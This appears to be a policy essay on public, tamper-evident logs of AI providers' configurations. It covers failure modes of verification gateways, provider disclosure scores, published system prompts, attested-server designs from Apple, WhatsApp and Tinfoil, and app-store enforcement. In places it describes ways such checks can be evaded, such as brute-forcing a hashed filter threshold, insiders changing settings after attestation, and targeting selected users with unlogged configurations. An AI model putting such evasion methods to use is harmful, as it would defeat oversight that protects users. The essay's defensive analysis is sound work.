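*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a registry that compares the hash of an AI agent's running system prompt with the registered hash at every call, and suspends the agent if they differ. Gatekeepers also need a rule for checks they can't complete, for example because the log is unreachable. They can either refuse the request (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Tsyrulnikov's draft requires verifiers to fail closed by rejecting any receipt that names an unknown method of hashing the weights.

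A company gateway, the software through which all of a firm's AI requests pass, might handle 1 million calls a day and contact the log at every call. If the log is unreachable 0.5% of the time, a gateway that fails closed, refusing calls whenever it can't reach the log, would refuse about 5,000 calls a day on average. These failures would come in bursts, leaving the firm without AI service for a total of almost 44 hours a year. Few managers would keep such a rule after the first long outage.

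Failing open keeps the service running but lets about 5,000 unchecked calls through each day. It also creates a bad incentive if the provider runs the log, because the provider could then suspend enforcement whenever it wanted by causing an outage.

The gateway can avoid much of this dilemma by not contacting the log at every call. As with certificates, the provider can send the promise along with the answer, and the gateway can verify it using a stored key. The gateway then only has to check the log later to confirm that the promised entry has appeared. It could allow a grace period of, say, three days, and refuse the configuration if it still can't confirm the entry. Even a single 44-hour log outage would then not cause any refusals. However, if a log fails to add promised entries, its provider could use an unlogged configuration for up to three days.

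The right default when a check fails also depends on the task. A hospital that uses a model to summarise urgent notes would probably keep it running and alert staff, while a bank that lets an AI agent move money has good reason to stop the agent.

### The secrecy objection

Providers can object that a public log would help attackers and rivals. Someone who can read a filter's rules can write requests that evade them, and a competitor can copy a system prompt that took months to refine. The objection is serious, and supporters of disclosure accept part of it. Schmalbach, for example, would keep safety thresholds and routing formulas out of public receipts. Each of the three main ways to answer the objection involves a tradeoff.

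The provider can log a hash of the configuration file and keep the text private, but a plain hash may not hide enough. If an attacker knows everything in the file except a filter's threshold, and knows that the threshold is between 0.00 and 1.00, they can hash all 101 two-decimal versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this, and the provider can reveal that number to an auditor later. The public, however, can't tell from a hash whether the provider corrected a typo or added an instruction to favour an advertiser. A short public label, such as "system prompt, commercial content", would help, but somebody has to check that the labels are accurate.

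Under delayed publication, the provider logs the hash at once and publishes the text after, say, 90 days, when anyone can confirm that the two match. Researchers and journalists could then reconstruct what happened, but users could not protect themselves in the meantime. A prompt that ran for two weeks, for example, would be out of use well before they could read it. The delay also does little to protect a filter that stays in use for years, because attackers could read its rules while it was still in use.

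Disclosing the logs only to auditors protects secrets best but leaves the public most dependent on trust. Certificate logs exposed Symantec's errors partly because anyone could search them, whereas a handful of auditors may lack time, skill or independence. Schmalbach proposes three levels of access: simple labels for the public, operational details for developers and administrators, and the fullest record for auditors. Every hidden field would be marked, with a reason, so outsiders could at least count what a provider withholds and challenge the reasons.

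A gatekeeper can set different rules for different parts of the configuration. For weights, a hash is enough, since publishing them would give away the product and few readers could interpret them. Filter thresholds are best left to auditors. The case for publication, at once or after a short delay, is strongest for system prompts, because ordinary users can read them and they are the most likely place for an instruction that works against users.

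## Finding out what providers will log without being forced

Companies sometimes log without being forced, as Cloudflare did with its certificates. If AI providers were likely to do the same, nobody would need to refuse them anything to make them log. By 2026 most large providers were announcing new models and publishing safety results, and two had published some of their system prompts. A few small services go further and keep a public log of the software they run.

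### What providers disclose today

The most detailed measurement is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall released in August 2026. It covers seven hosts and nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. One researcher used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each company, and answered four separate questions about each host. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 items of evidence supported the scores.

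The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. These totals are only a loose guide to configuration logging because they also include points for things like giving long notice before retiring a model, so the counts for single practices are more useful.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
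| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Document a way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| List which version each short name currently leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Let an outsider match the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Disclose which dated version the chatbot runs | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

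The scores of zero are the most reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and appendices for counterexamples before accepting them. But these scores reflect only what outsiders can see, so a company that scores zero may still keep good internal records.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can call a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the report which dated version it tested. Anthropic comes closest to linking its evaluations to the model it serves, since it names the fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated. Even so, a customer cannot check that the weights, prompt and filters behind an answer are the ones Anthropic tested. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes that developers put a hash of each deployed version into the model's name and record the safety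 tests on attested hardware.

Two hosts already do part of this. Together AI is the only one of the seven that states the numerical precision of individual models. Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a researcher can request the exact version they tested months earlier. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies. But Abraham and Bucknall reasonably infer from such examples that the other companies could disclose similar details and choose not to.

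A developer's log would not cover the hosts that resell its models. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies by default a content filter that OpenAI's API does not have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. Each host would need to log its own settings and dates.

Some companies also restrict outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine as limiting benchmarking in their terms of service, though only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses against building competing products that could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The risk is real, at least for rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A gatekeeper that relies on output tests should therefore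 get written permission for them.

### Published system prompts

Few companies publish their system prompts. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists only Anthropic and xAI as publishing theirs as of 3 June 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published none for their deployed models. The institute had found the same two publishers in November 2025.

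Anthropic has published prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it keeps earlier versions online. Outsiders read them. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, for example, the independent researcher Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt had a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. An automated summary in Willison's archive also lists a change that users might well want to know about, the removal of rules meant to stop Claude from encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking.

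But the collection has large gaps. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that the updates do not apply to its API, and that it publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

Willison found another gap by asking Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations. The model's answer gave detailed rules for the tool, which the published prompt did not mention. According to that answer, the rules came from extra blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds for each enabled feature. Models' descriptions of their own instructions are not always reliable, but this model at least had rules that were not in the published text.

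Anthropic also leaves out the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool. It added a 100-word limit to Claude Code in April 2026, and someone who read every prompt Anthropic published that month would have missed the change.

xAI started publishing prompts after two incidents with its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. On 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), another unauthorized change led Grok to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI responded within days. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists its promises: to publish the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team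 to monitor Grok around the clock.

The public record of Grok's prompts proved incomplete in its first serious test. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to three instructions. One was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison noted that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Outsiders could identify the omission only because xAI quoted the missing line in its explanation.

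As of June 2026, xAI had last updated the collection in December 2025. That may be why, in April, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes prompts for its chat products.

### How a web page differs from a signed log

Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine companies, using sources they consulted in May 2026, and describe no signed, append-only log of configurations at any of them. The existing records are mostly ordinary web pages. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, which list changes to its API, were still an ordinary web page in November 2026.

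The owner of a web page can rewrite it at any time. In an earlier copy of its system prompts page, Anthropic did not mention unpublished versions. The newer wording is more candid, so there is no reason to suspect bad faith, but someone who sees only the current page cannot tell that it changed. By September 2026 Anthropic had also split its single page of prompts into one page per model.

Willison runs software that checks the site once a day and saves what it finds. This second record is valuable, but it depends on one volunteer and would be hard to use in a dispute. If Anthropic denied having published a particular prompt, Willison could show only a saved copy, which anyone could have typed. A signed log would settle the dispute, because a company that had altered an earlier entry could not produce a consistency proof.

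A GitHub repository like xAI's offers more protection than a web page, because each saved version contains a hash of the one before. But the owner can replace the whole history, and authors can set any dates they like. Willison openly gave the entries in his archive the dates of the original prompts, although software created the entries much later.

### Disclosure fell in 2025

Voluntary disclosure does not appear to be growing, which weakens the case for waiting for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of their models on society. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

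Changes in method probably explain part of the fall. The 2025 edition had new indicators and new companies, including xAI and Alibaba. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six points or fewer.

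The differences between companies matter more for logging than the average does. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that mainly sell to businesses consistently scored higher than those that sell to consumers. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a comparison of providers' logs would push the worst providers to improve but would not move the largest ones to the top.

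Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information that companies share privately. A confidential report may satisfy a regulator, but it leaves customers and researchers with no record to check.

### Small providers whose product is privacy

Tinfoil is a small company that runs AI models on attested servers and promises that not even its own staff can read customers' data. Customers can check this only if they know what software the servers run, so the company built a log into the service. According to its documentation, a connection works as follows.

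1. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its server software. GitHub's computers build the program and calculate the measurement that a server running it should produce.
2. The measurement goes into Sigstore, a public append-only log for software that the Linux Foundation manages.
3. When a server starts, its processor produces an attestation report, which also covers an encryption key that the server has just created.
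4. Before sending any data, the customer's software obtains the log record and the server's report, checks the signatures on both, and compares the two measurements.
5. If they differ, the software stops with an error. If they match, it encrypts the request with the key from the report and sends it.

A customer's request first reaches a router, which passes it to a server running the chosen model. The router checks each model server in the same way. Its own measured software specifies which code repository to trust for each model, so Tinfoil cannot switch a model to different code without publishing a new version of the router. The logged configuration therefore includes routing, which is invisible at most providers.

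Tinfoil also uses the certificate logs. Each server puts a hash of its attestation report into its website certificate, and certificate authorities have to log certificates, so every server start leaves a public trace. Tinfoil doesn't yet offer a supported tool for auditing those traces later, so in practice customers depend on the check at connection time.

By default, the customer's software accepts any currently valid release from the right repository. Tinfoil can therefore change its software without asking customers, as long as it logs the change. Customers who want to approve each version can restrict their software to one release, but this feature is still in testing. The same default would work well for a configuration log, because its purpose is to record changes rather than prevent them.

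Servan-Schreiber and Berra (2025) report in *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* that the first version of the check for web browsers was an 80-megabyte download and sometimes delayed the page by more than 15 seconds. The rewritten version is under 50 kilobytes. They acknowledge that Tinfoil's web server still delivers the checking program, so a compromised server could send selected users a false one. A browser extension in development would compare the program with a public log before running it.

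Tinfoil also assumes that nobody can extract the secret keys inside its processors, so the TEE.fail attack is a threat here too.

The open-source prototype *OpenPcc* offers similar protection on hardware that anyone can buy, and includes a public software log. In tests with a small model, Llama 3 8B, it increased the computing time for each request by less than 10%. The paper also compares existing designs for private AI services. Apple publishes its server software in a public log. Google has a working service and Anthropic has described a design, but neither has published the programs or their source code.

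These small services have less to hide than frontier providers. Tinfoil runs open-source software, so publishing the code reveals no trade secrets. It also wrote the customer software that won't connect to unlogged servers, so in effect it enforces logging on itself. A company will accept that arrangement if customers come to it for proof, but most customers choose a frontier provider because its model is better.

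### Automatic and optional logs for software packages

Programmers face a similar problem when they download packages of other people's code, because a package might not be the one its author released. Two kinds of public log address this, and they differ in who has to act.

By default, the download tool for the Go programming language checks each package a programmer adds against a public log of hashes, and stops if the downloaded copy doesn't match. If the package isn't in the log, the log's operator fetches it and adds its hash. Package authors don't have to do anything, so the log covers practically every public package that people use. Programmers can switch the check off, for example when they use private code.

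npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, use an optional system. Servan-Schreiber and Berra mention that both support signed records in Sigstore, as does Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux. These records can show where and from what source code someone built a package, which Go's log does not. But publishers choose whether to provide them, and the standard installation tools accept packages without them. A collection can therefore support such records while many of its packages have none.

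An optional log can stay optional for a long time, because enforcing it while few publishers take part would block too many honest ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 packages, ten of them malicious and without records. If 20% of the 990 honest packages have records, a tool that rejects every package without one would block 792 honest packages to stop the ten malicious ones. If 99% have records, it would block only about ten honest packages. So the tool's developers have little reason to require records until most publishers provide them, and publishers have little reason to provide them until the tool requires them. Chrome avoided this problem with certificates by enforcing its rule in stages.

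AI services cannot copy Go's solution, because it works only if the log's operator can download the package. Nobody outside a frontier provider can download its system prompt or filters, so the provider has to create the entry itself, as with npm and PyPI.

### Reasons a frontier provider might volunteer

An incident can make disclosure attractive as a way to repair trust. xAI responded quickly to its May 2025 incident, but its later record suggests that little of this openness may last. Anthropic's experience also gives limited support. After its changes to Claude Code caused complaints in spring 2026, the company published a detailed explanation with dates, but in September Willison still regretted that it did not publish the tool's prompts. Both companies explained a past failure without creating a complete and lasting record of later changes.

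Competition could also lead more providers to log their configuration changes. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that evidence of trustworthy processes could push developers to compete on trustworthiness. Chan's example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that probably encouraged other developers to publish similar documents. In a more recent example, OpenAI and Anthropic have published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and Meta has promised to publish one.

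System prompts are a closer comparison to configuration logs, but almost two years after Anthropic began publishing its prompts, only one of the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had done the same. That company, xAI, had incidents of its own to explain. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges in their scaling policies to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Companies can stop keeping a voluntary log in the same way.

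Outside pressure has had some effect. When researchers asked companies in 2024 to submit reports for the transparency index, the companies that took part disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Making the request took the researchers far less work than a regulation would have taken a government. The improvement did not last into the next edition, though, so anyone who obtains a voluntary log should plan to keep checking it.

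The best argument for voluntary logging is that it costs little. Providers already need internal records of what they deploy, and software could add a hash to a public log each time a new configuration goes live. The imaginary provider with $20 billion in revenue would recover its $5 million logging cost if the log raised revenue by 0.025%, or by 0.05% if half of the extra revenue went on serving the new customers. One or two large contracts might bring in that much.

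But the entries themselves could also cost the provider money. Suppose the log creates a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit that the company would otherwise have won. That adds $10 million to the expected yearly cost, twice the cost of running the log. These figures are invented, but a company facing this kind of risk might decline to log even if the technology were free.

### Reasons to hold back

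Chan accepts that some information would help competitors or attackers, and no provider is likely to publish its filter thresholds voluntarily. The evidence is more encouraging for prompts. Anthropic has published its core prompt since 2024 and remains one of the leading developers, so publication has evidently not done it serious harm. It may have kept the more valuable parts private, though, including its tool instructions and the prompts for Claude Code. A provider could protect the text by logging only hashes of its files, with random numbers added before hashing. Rivals would still learn when the provider changes its configuration and could compare those dates with changes in quality.

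Legal risk is harder to judge. Lawsuits against AI companies over deaths and copyright have multiplied, and a public log would give plaintiffs the exact dates of changes. If a company had weakened a rule about self-harm a week before a user's death, the user's family could easily find the change. Courts can often order companies to hand over internal records anyway, so the log would mainly make the evidence easier to find. It could also help a company prove that a safeguard was active on a particular day. Anthropic published its new rule on song lyrics while the publishers' lawsuit was in the news, which suggests that legal risk does not always prevent disclosure. A company's lawyers may still see more danger than benefit in a permanent record that the company cannot edit.

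Providers also want to experiment quickly, and may test many versions of a prompt at once, each on a small share of users. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log changes to prompts, filters, routing and other components within a fixed period, and they expect resistance because this would add costs, invite audits and reduce flexibility. This objection is strong if an employee has to write and approve a public explanation for every experiment, but weak if the deployment software creates the entries automatically. Automatic entries would also prevent gaps like the one xAI's manual updates left. Willison recommended automatic updates to xAI after the July incident.

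A provider may also hesitate to go first. Chan notes that attestation of the production system prompt could slow a service down, and that a developer might accept this only if others did too. Chan suggests that developers announce that they plan to introduce attestation, so that each knows what the others intend. This might help developers accept a shared slowdown, but an announcement doesn't bind anyone, and the company that delays longest keeps any advantage in speed.

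On this evidence, frontier providers will probably continue to announce new models and retirement dates voluntarily, and more of them may publish the main prompt of a consumer app. They have much less reason to log filters, routing, small experiments or embarrassing changes. A gatekeeper can make its first demands easier to defend by choosing practices that at least one company already follows, because a provider that refuses would have to explain why it cannot do the same. Examples include dated prompts from Anthropic, stated precision from Together AI and content hashes from Replicate.

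## Using devices, apps and app stores

For a few AI services, one company controls both the servers and the software on the user's device, so that software already acts as a gatekeeper, much as a browser does. Apple's devices withhold certain AI requests from any server whose software is missing from a public log, and WhatsApp applies a similar rule to its message summaries. But each company checks only its own service, and getting a device maker or an app store to demand the same of ChatGPT or Grok would be much harder.

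### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, runs small models on the device and sends harder requests to a server system called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple promises that the servers use a request only to answer it, delete it afterwards and never show it to Apple's staff. Apple could break this promise if it could quietly change the servers' software, so the device checks that software before sending a request. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request proceeds as follows.

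1. Apple adds the measurements (hashes) of each software release to an append-only public log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days.
2. The device asks for a set of available servers. Another company relays the traffic and hides the device's internet address, so Apple's systems don't know whose request they are placing.
3. Each server supplies an attestation of the software it is running, along with a certificate that Apple issued after inspecting the hardware.
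4. The device checks the certificate and looks for the attested measurements in the log.
5. If they match a logged release, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. If they don't match, the device sends nothing.

When the check fails, the user gets an alert. Apple tells users that the likely cause is an outage or a connection problem, and in very rare cases an attack. Features that run on the device keep working, so Apple can fail closed without much harm to users, who might, for example, be unable to get a long email summarised for an hour.

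The relay in step 2 protects privacy and also makes it harder to target individual users. A provider that knows who is asking can send a few chosen users to servers with a different configuration, which outside testers would probably never reach. Apple's system can't select users by identity, so anyone who wanted to target one person would have to compromise a large part of the service.

Outsiders have tested some of this. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that both follow the published protocol. But they found differences between Apple's documentation and the running service. For example, Apple's published source code verifies the signature on one type of access token, but the production servers did not seem to. This flaw does not affect the log check, but it shows that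 an outsider who knows which program a server runs may not know which of its options are switched on.

The same researchers point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from it. Finding out what a logged release does means studying the compiled software, which takes specialist skill. The model is even harder to examine. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, the researchers found the same model behind all their experiments, although Apple had announced a new one in January. A readable log entry for each model would have shown which one was in use without any experiments.

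### Apple's rules on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs its most demanding features on NVIDIA chips. Apple had built its latest models with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that only Apple approves the software and that its devices trust no other software.

Apple's check needed more from Google than an ordinary cloud contract would provide. On a normal cloud server, the customer's program runs on top of the cloud company's software, which the customer cannot inspect. Apple decided that outsiders must be able to examine every layer, from the firmware up. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple therefore built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath Apple's programs. Apple also keeps an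 append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. Attestation must use security chips from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if someone tampered with it.

This is the closest existing case of a client gatekeeper getting another large AI company to open part of its systems. But Apple had unusual leverage because it was also the customer, and Google presumably wanted the business. Google also opened only the layer beneath Apple's service, and did not agree to log the configuration of its own Gemini app.

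Splitting the work between two companies has mixed effects on trust. Apple approves the software but does not own these servers, which makes the servers' attestation more convincing. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that users now have to trust more vendors, more firmware and more supply chains. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

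### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. An AI summary of unread messages would normally break that protection, because the model has to process the unencrypted text. Meta addresses this with Private Processing, a set of attested servers that resembles PCC in most respects. The main difference is that an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the log.

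Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in the version updated in October 2026, sets out how a new component gets into service. Meta archives the file and sends its hash to Cloudflare. Cloudflare gives the hash a number and a time, signs the result and returns it. Meta's servers then present this signature, along with their attestation, whenever a phone connects. The phone accepts the server only if all of the following hold:

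- the attestation is genuine and answers a random number that the phone has just sent;
- Cloudflare's signature is valid and comes from the right log, since each type of component has its own;
- the signature has not expired, which happens after weeks for the basic server image and after months for a model;
- the component is not on a list of withdrawn versions, which Meta republishes every three hours.

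Expiry solves a problem that logging alone does not. An old version with a known security flaw stays in the log forever, and a phone that checked only for an entry would keep accepting it. A configuration log would have the same weakness if a provider returned to a prompt it had publicly withdrawn, so the gatekeeper would have to check that the entry is current as well as genuine.

Users can also switch on reports that record each request, the attestation of the servers that handled it and Cloudflare's signatures. They can save these reports on their phones. If a summary seemed wrong or slanted, they could show which logged components had produced it. No frontier provider's chatbot offers a comparable record for each answer.

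### What two security reviews found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before launch, and both found faults in the log checks. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work. One was that phones did not check the age of a log signature, so an attacker could have kept using an outdated server image indefinitely. Meta fixed this and 15 others.

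Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The phones checked that Cloudflare had signed an entry but not which log it belonged to, so an entry in a test log that nobody monitored would have passed. On the servers, the check of the model and prompt files could fail without stopping the service. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) adds that the servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A Meta insider could have used those settings to change what the software did, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta fixed all of these problems before launch and left eight minor issues unresolved.

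Experienced engineers had designed these expensive checks, which would still have let unlogged software through. Any rule for a configuration log should therefore require tests with deliberately wrong entries. Trail of Bits concluded that such tests would have caught many of the faults it found.

According to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), Cloudflare signs each numbered log entry separately, without linking it to the one before. If Meta and Cloudflare colluded, they could give a new observer a different version of an old entry. To be sure of detecting this in a log with 1,000 entries, two observers would have to compare all 1,000, whereas with a hash tree they could compare one root. Meta replied that later versions would not depend on trusting a third party. In October 2026, its documentation still described a simple log without a tree.

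Cloudflare is also not fully independent. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that it has contractual duties to Meta but not to WhatsApp's users, who must rely on its wish to protect its reputation. An AI provider that hired its own log operator would create the same weakness. A gatekeeper could avoid this by deciding which operators are acceptable, as browsers do for certificate logs.

### Which parts of the configuration the logs cover

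Apple and Meta designed their logs to protect private data, not to record everything that shapes an answer. The table compares what the logs cover.

| Part of the configuration | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Apple logs it and publishes the compiled programs | Meta logs it and releases the programs to eligible researchers |
| Weights | Apple protects them from tampering but keeps the model closed | Meta logs a hash and keeps the weights private |
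| System prompt | At least part of the prompt comes from the device, outside the server log | Meta logs a hash and keeps the text private |
| Safety filters | The log covers filters that are part of the server software | Meta logs hashes of the filter thresholds and database |
| Routing | The device chooses between its own model and the cloud, outside the server log | The log covers the program that passes requests between models |
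| Tools | The log covers the software for tools, but not data from outside servers | Web search results come from outside the logged system |
| Numerical precision | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Meta's log comes close to a full configuration log. It has separate sections for twelve kinds of component, including prompts, models, content-filter thresholds and even a list of trending topics. If Meta changes the prompt for summaries, a new hash has to appear in the log, or phones will reject the servers. Outsiders can't read the change itself, because only reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements see the prompts and models. NCC Group's reviewers read the prompts and judged them fit for their purpose, but they looked at the versions in use in early 2025.

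Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest that Meta could deposit the private files with a third party. If a dispute arose, that party could hash the deposited prompt and compare the result with the log to establish what the servers had been running. AI providers that refuse to publish their prompts could do the same.

Apple's log has a stronger structure but covers less. Its programs are open to anyone who can analyse them. But Apple can also change some server settings while the servers are running, according to the contents page of its security guide, as recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* argues that a log entry identifies an approved release but does not establish how that release, its settings or its model will behave. Some of the configuration is on the device, which assembles each request, including the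 prompt and the choice of model. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device also decides in the background whether to use the cloud. Apple could change the instructions that accompany a request through an ordinary software update, without adding an entry to the PCC log.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It gives Pixel phones a similar connection to Gemini models on protected servers, and the phone checks the servers' attestation before it sends anything. Google has not published its programs, as the *OpenPcc* comparison noted, so outsiders can examine much less of this system than of PCC. NCC Group reviewed this system too and concluded that Google had tightly limited the risk of improper access to users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to allow that access.

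### Gatekeepers that police themselves

That qualification applies to all three services. Their checks protect well against a rogue employee or an intruder, who would have to put malicious software into a log where others might find it. They protect much less well against a decision by the company itself.

If Meta added the first section's instruction to favour an advertiser's products to its prompt for message summaries, it would send the new hash to Cloudflare, Cloudflare would sign it and every phone would accept it. The public would learn that the prompt had changed and when. Apple might put the instruction in a server release, where researchers could find it, but possibly not until the advertising campaign was over.

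Apple and Meta write the software that performs the check, so they can also change the rule by removing the check in the next update. They couldn't keep the change completely secret, because the software is on millions of devices and researchers reverse-engineer it. But WhatsApp's source code is not public, and finding such a change could take weeks of skilled work. With certificates, by contrast, Google enforces the rule on issuers that have no control over Chrome.

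Self-policing has the advantage that the company pays for it willingly. Apple and Meta want users to trust them with private data, so the log is part of the product, as it is for Tinfoil. Apple and Meta have also shown that the check works on ordinary phones and can cover prompts and filters as well as programs. A frontier provider could no longer argue that the technology is too slow or immature for consumer use, but it could still fairly say that rebuilding a much larger and faster-changing service around attested servers would take years.

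### Could a device check other companies' services?

A phone's operating system could apply the same test to any AI service and refuse to connect to one without a valid log entry. Apple's certificate rule, which applies beyond Safari, is a precedent. But Apple does not hold other companies' AI services to PCC's standard. When Apple Intelligence passes a question to ChatGPT, the request goes to OpenAI's own servers, which the PCC log does not cover.

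The five questions from the history of browsers help explain why. Apple's and Google's systems run nearly all smartphones outside China, so a refusal would reach most of a provider's consumers. It would not affect business customers, whose servers call the provider's API directly. The check would be quick, as PCC has demonstrated, but it would work only for providers that send the evidence. No large provider does this for its chatbot today, so a phone that enforced the rule now would have to block ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. No phone maker would do that, because customers would blame the phone.

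An operating system also can't easily identify what to block. It can recognise a certificate because certificates arrive in a standard format at the start of every secure connection, but an AI answer looks like any other data. An app can also fetch the answer through its developer's own server, so the phone may never contact the AI company. The operating system could enforce the rule only for apps that declare their AI use or call the model through a standard function.

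Apple may already have such a function. Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*, a guide for developers, reports that apps can now switch from the model on the device to PCC's larger model by changing one line of code, because both use the same programming interface. Developers who make this change get a logged service without building anything. If Apple opened the interface to other companies' models, it could make a log entry a condition of access. Exclusion would be a far milder penalty than blocking connections, because an excluded provider would keep its own app and lose only some convenience and reach.

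### What app stores require of AI apps

App stores have a more familiar penalty, since they reject and remove apps every day. Their rules on AI mostly concern content and consent. Since November 2025, Apple's review guidelines have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with a third party's AI, and to get explicit permission first. The guidelines also make developers responsible for chatbots that are not part of the app's own code. Developers must filter objectionable material from these chatbots and let users report it. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users flag offensive output without leaving the app. Neither store requires developers to record which model, prompt or filters their servers are running.

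A controversy over Grok in January 2026 tested how willing the stores are to act against a large AI company. Users had been getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until the problem was fixed, and a coalition of advocacy groups followed with open letters. X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, and a few days later announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Neither store removed the apps that month.

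The stores may have contributed to the change by pressing xAI in private, as reviewers often do with developers. But by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation, so it is hard to say how much the threat of removal mattered. The episode suggests that the stores hesitate to remove a major AI app even when the harm is severe and well publicised, and a missing log entry would give them far less reason to do so.

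The case also shows a technical problem with using app review. X could loosen or tighten Grok's limits by changing the configuration on its servers, without submitting a new version of the app. A reviewer can examine the app's code and try a few prompts, but the answers reflect the server's configuration at that moment, which may later change.

### Turning app review into a log check

Reviewers could, however, require a check inside the app, because they can see the app's code. They might require any app whose main purpose is to give access to an AI model to verify the server's attestation and log entry before it sends a prompt, and to stop if the check fails. Reviewers would then test the app against a server with a deliberately wrong log entry, and reject the app if it kept working. Once approved, the app would enforce the rule at every connection, as WhatsApp does.

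The weakness is that the AI provider writes the app, so it could add an exception to the check that applies only to some users or switches on after review. Apple and Google could prevent this by building the check into the operating system, where providers couldn't alter it. They could also start by requiring a declaration, similar to the privacy labels that Apple has required since 2020, which describe the data that developers collect. A declaration is easy to introduce, but the stores mostly don't verify what developers declare.

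App stores have moved slowly even on simpler rules. In 2016 Apple announced that apps would have to use properly encrypted connections by the end of the year, but in December it extended the deadline without setting a new date. Encryption was by then cheap and widely available, unlike attestation of frontier models today.

### The web and the WAICT proposal

A rule for apps would not cover the provider's website. If a store removed ChatGPT or Grok, users could still reach it through a browser on the same phone. A check inside a web page is also less reliable than one inside an app, because the server that delivers the page could send selected users a false check. Tinfoil acknowledges that its own web check has this weakness.

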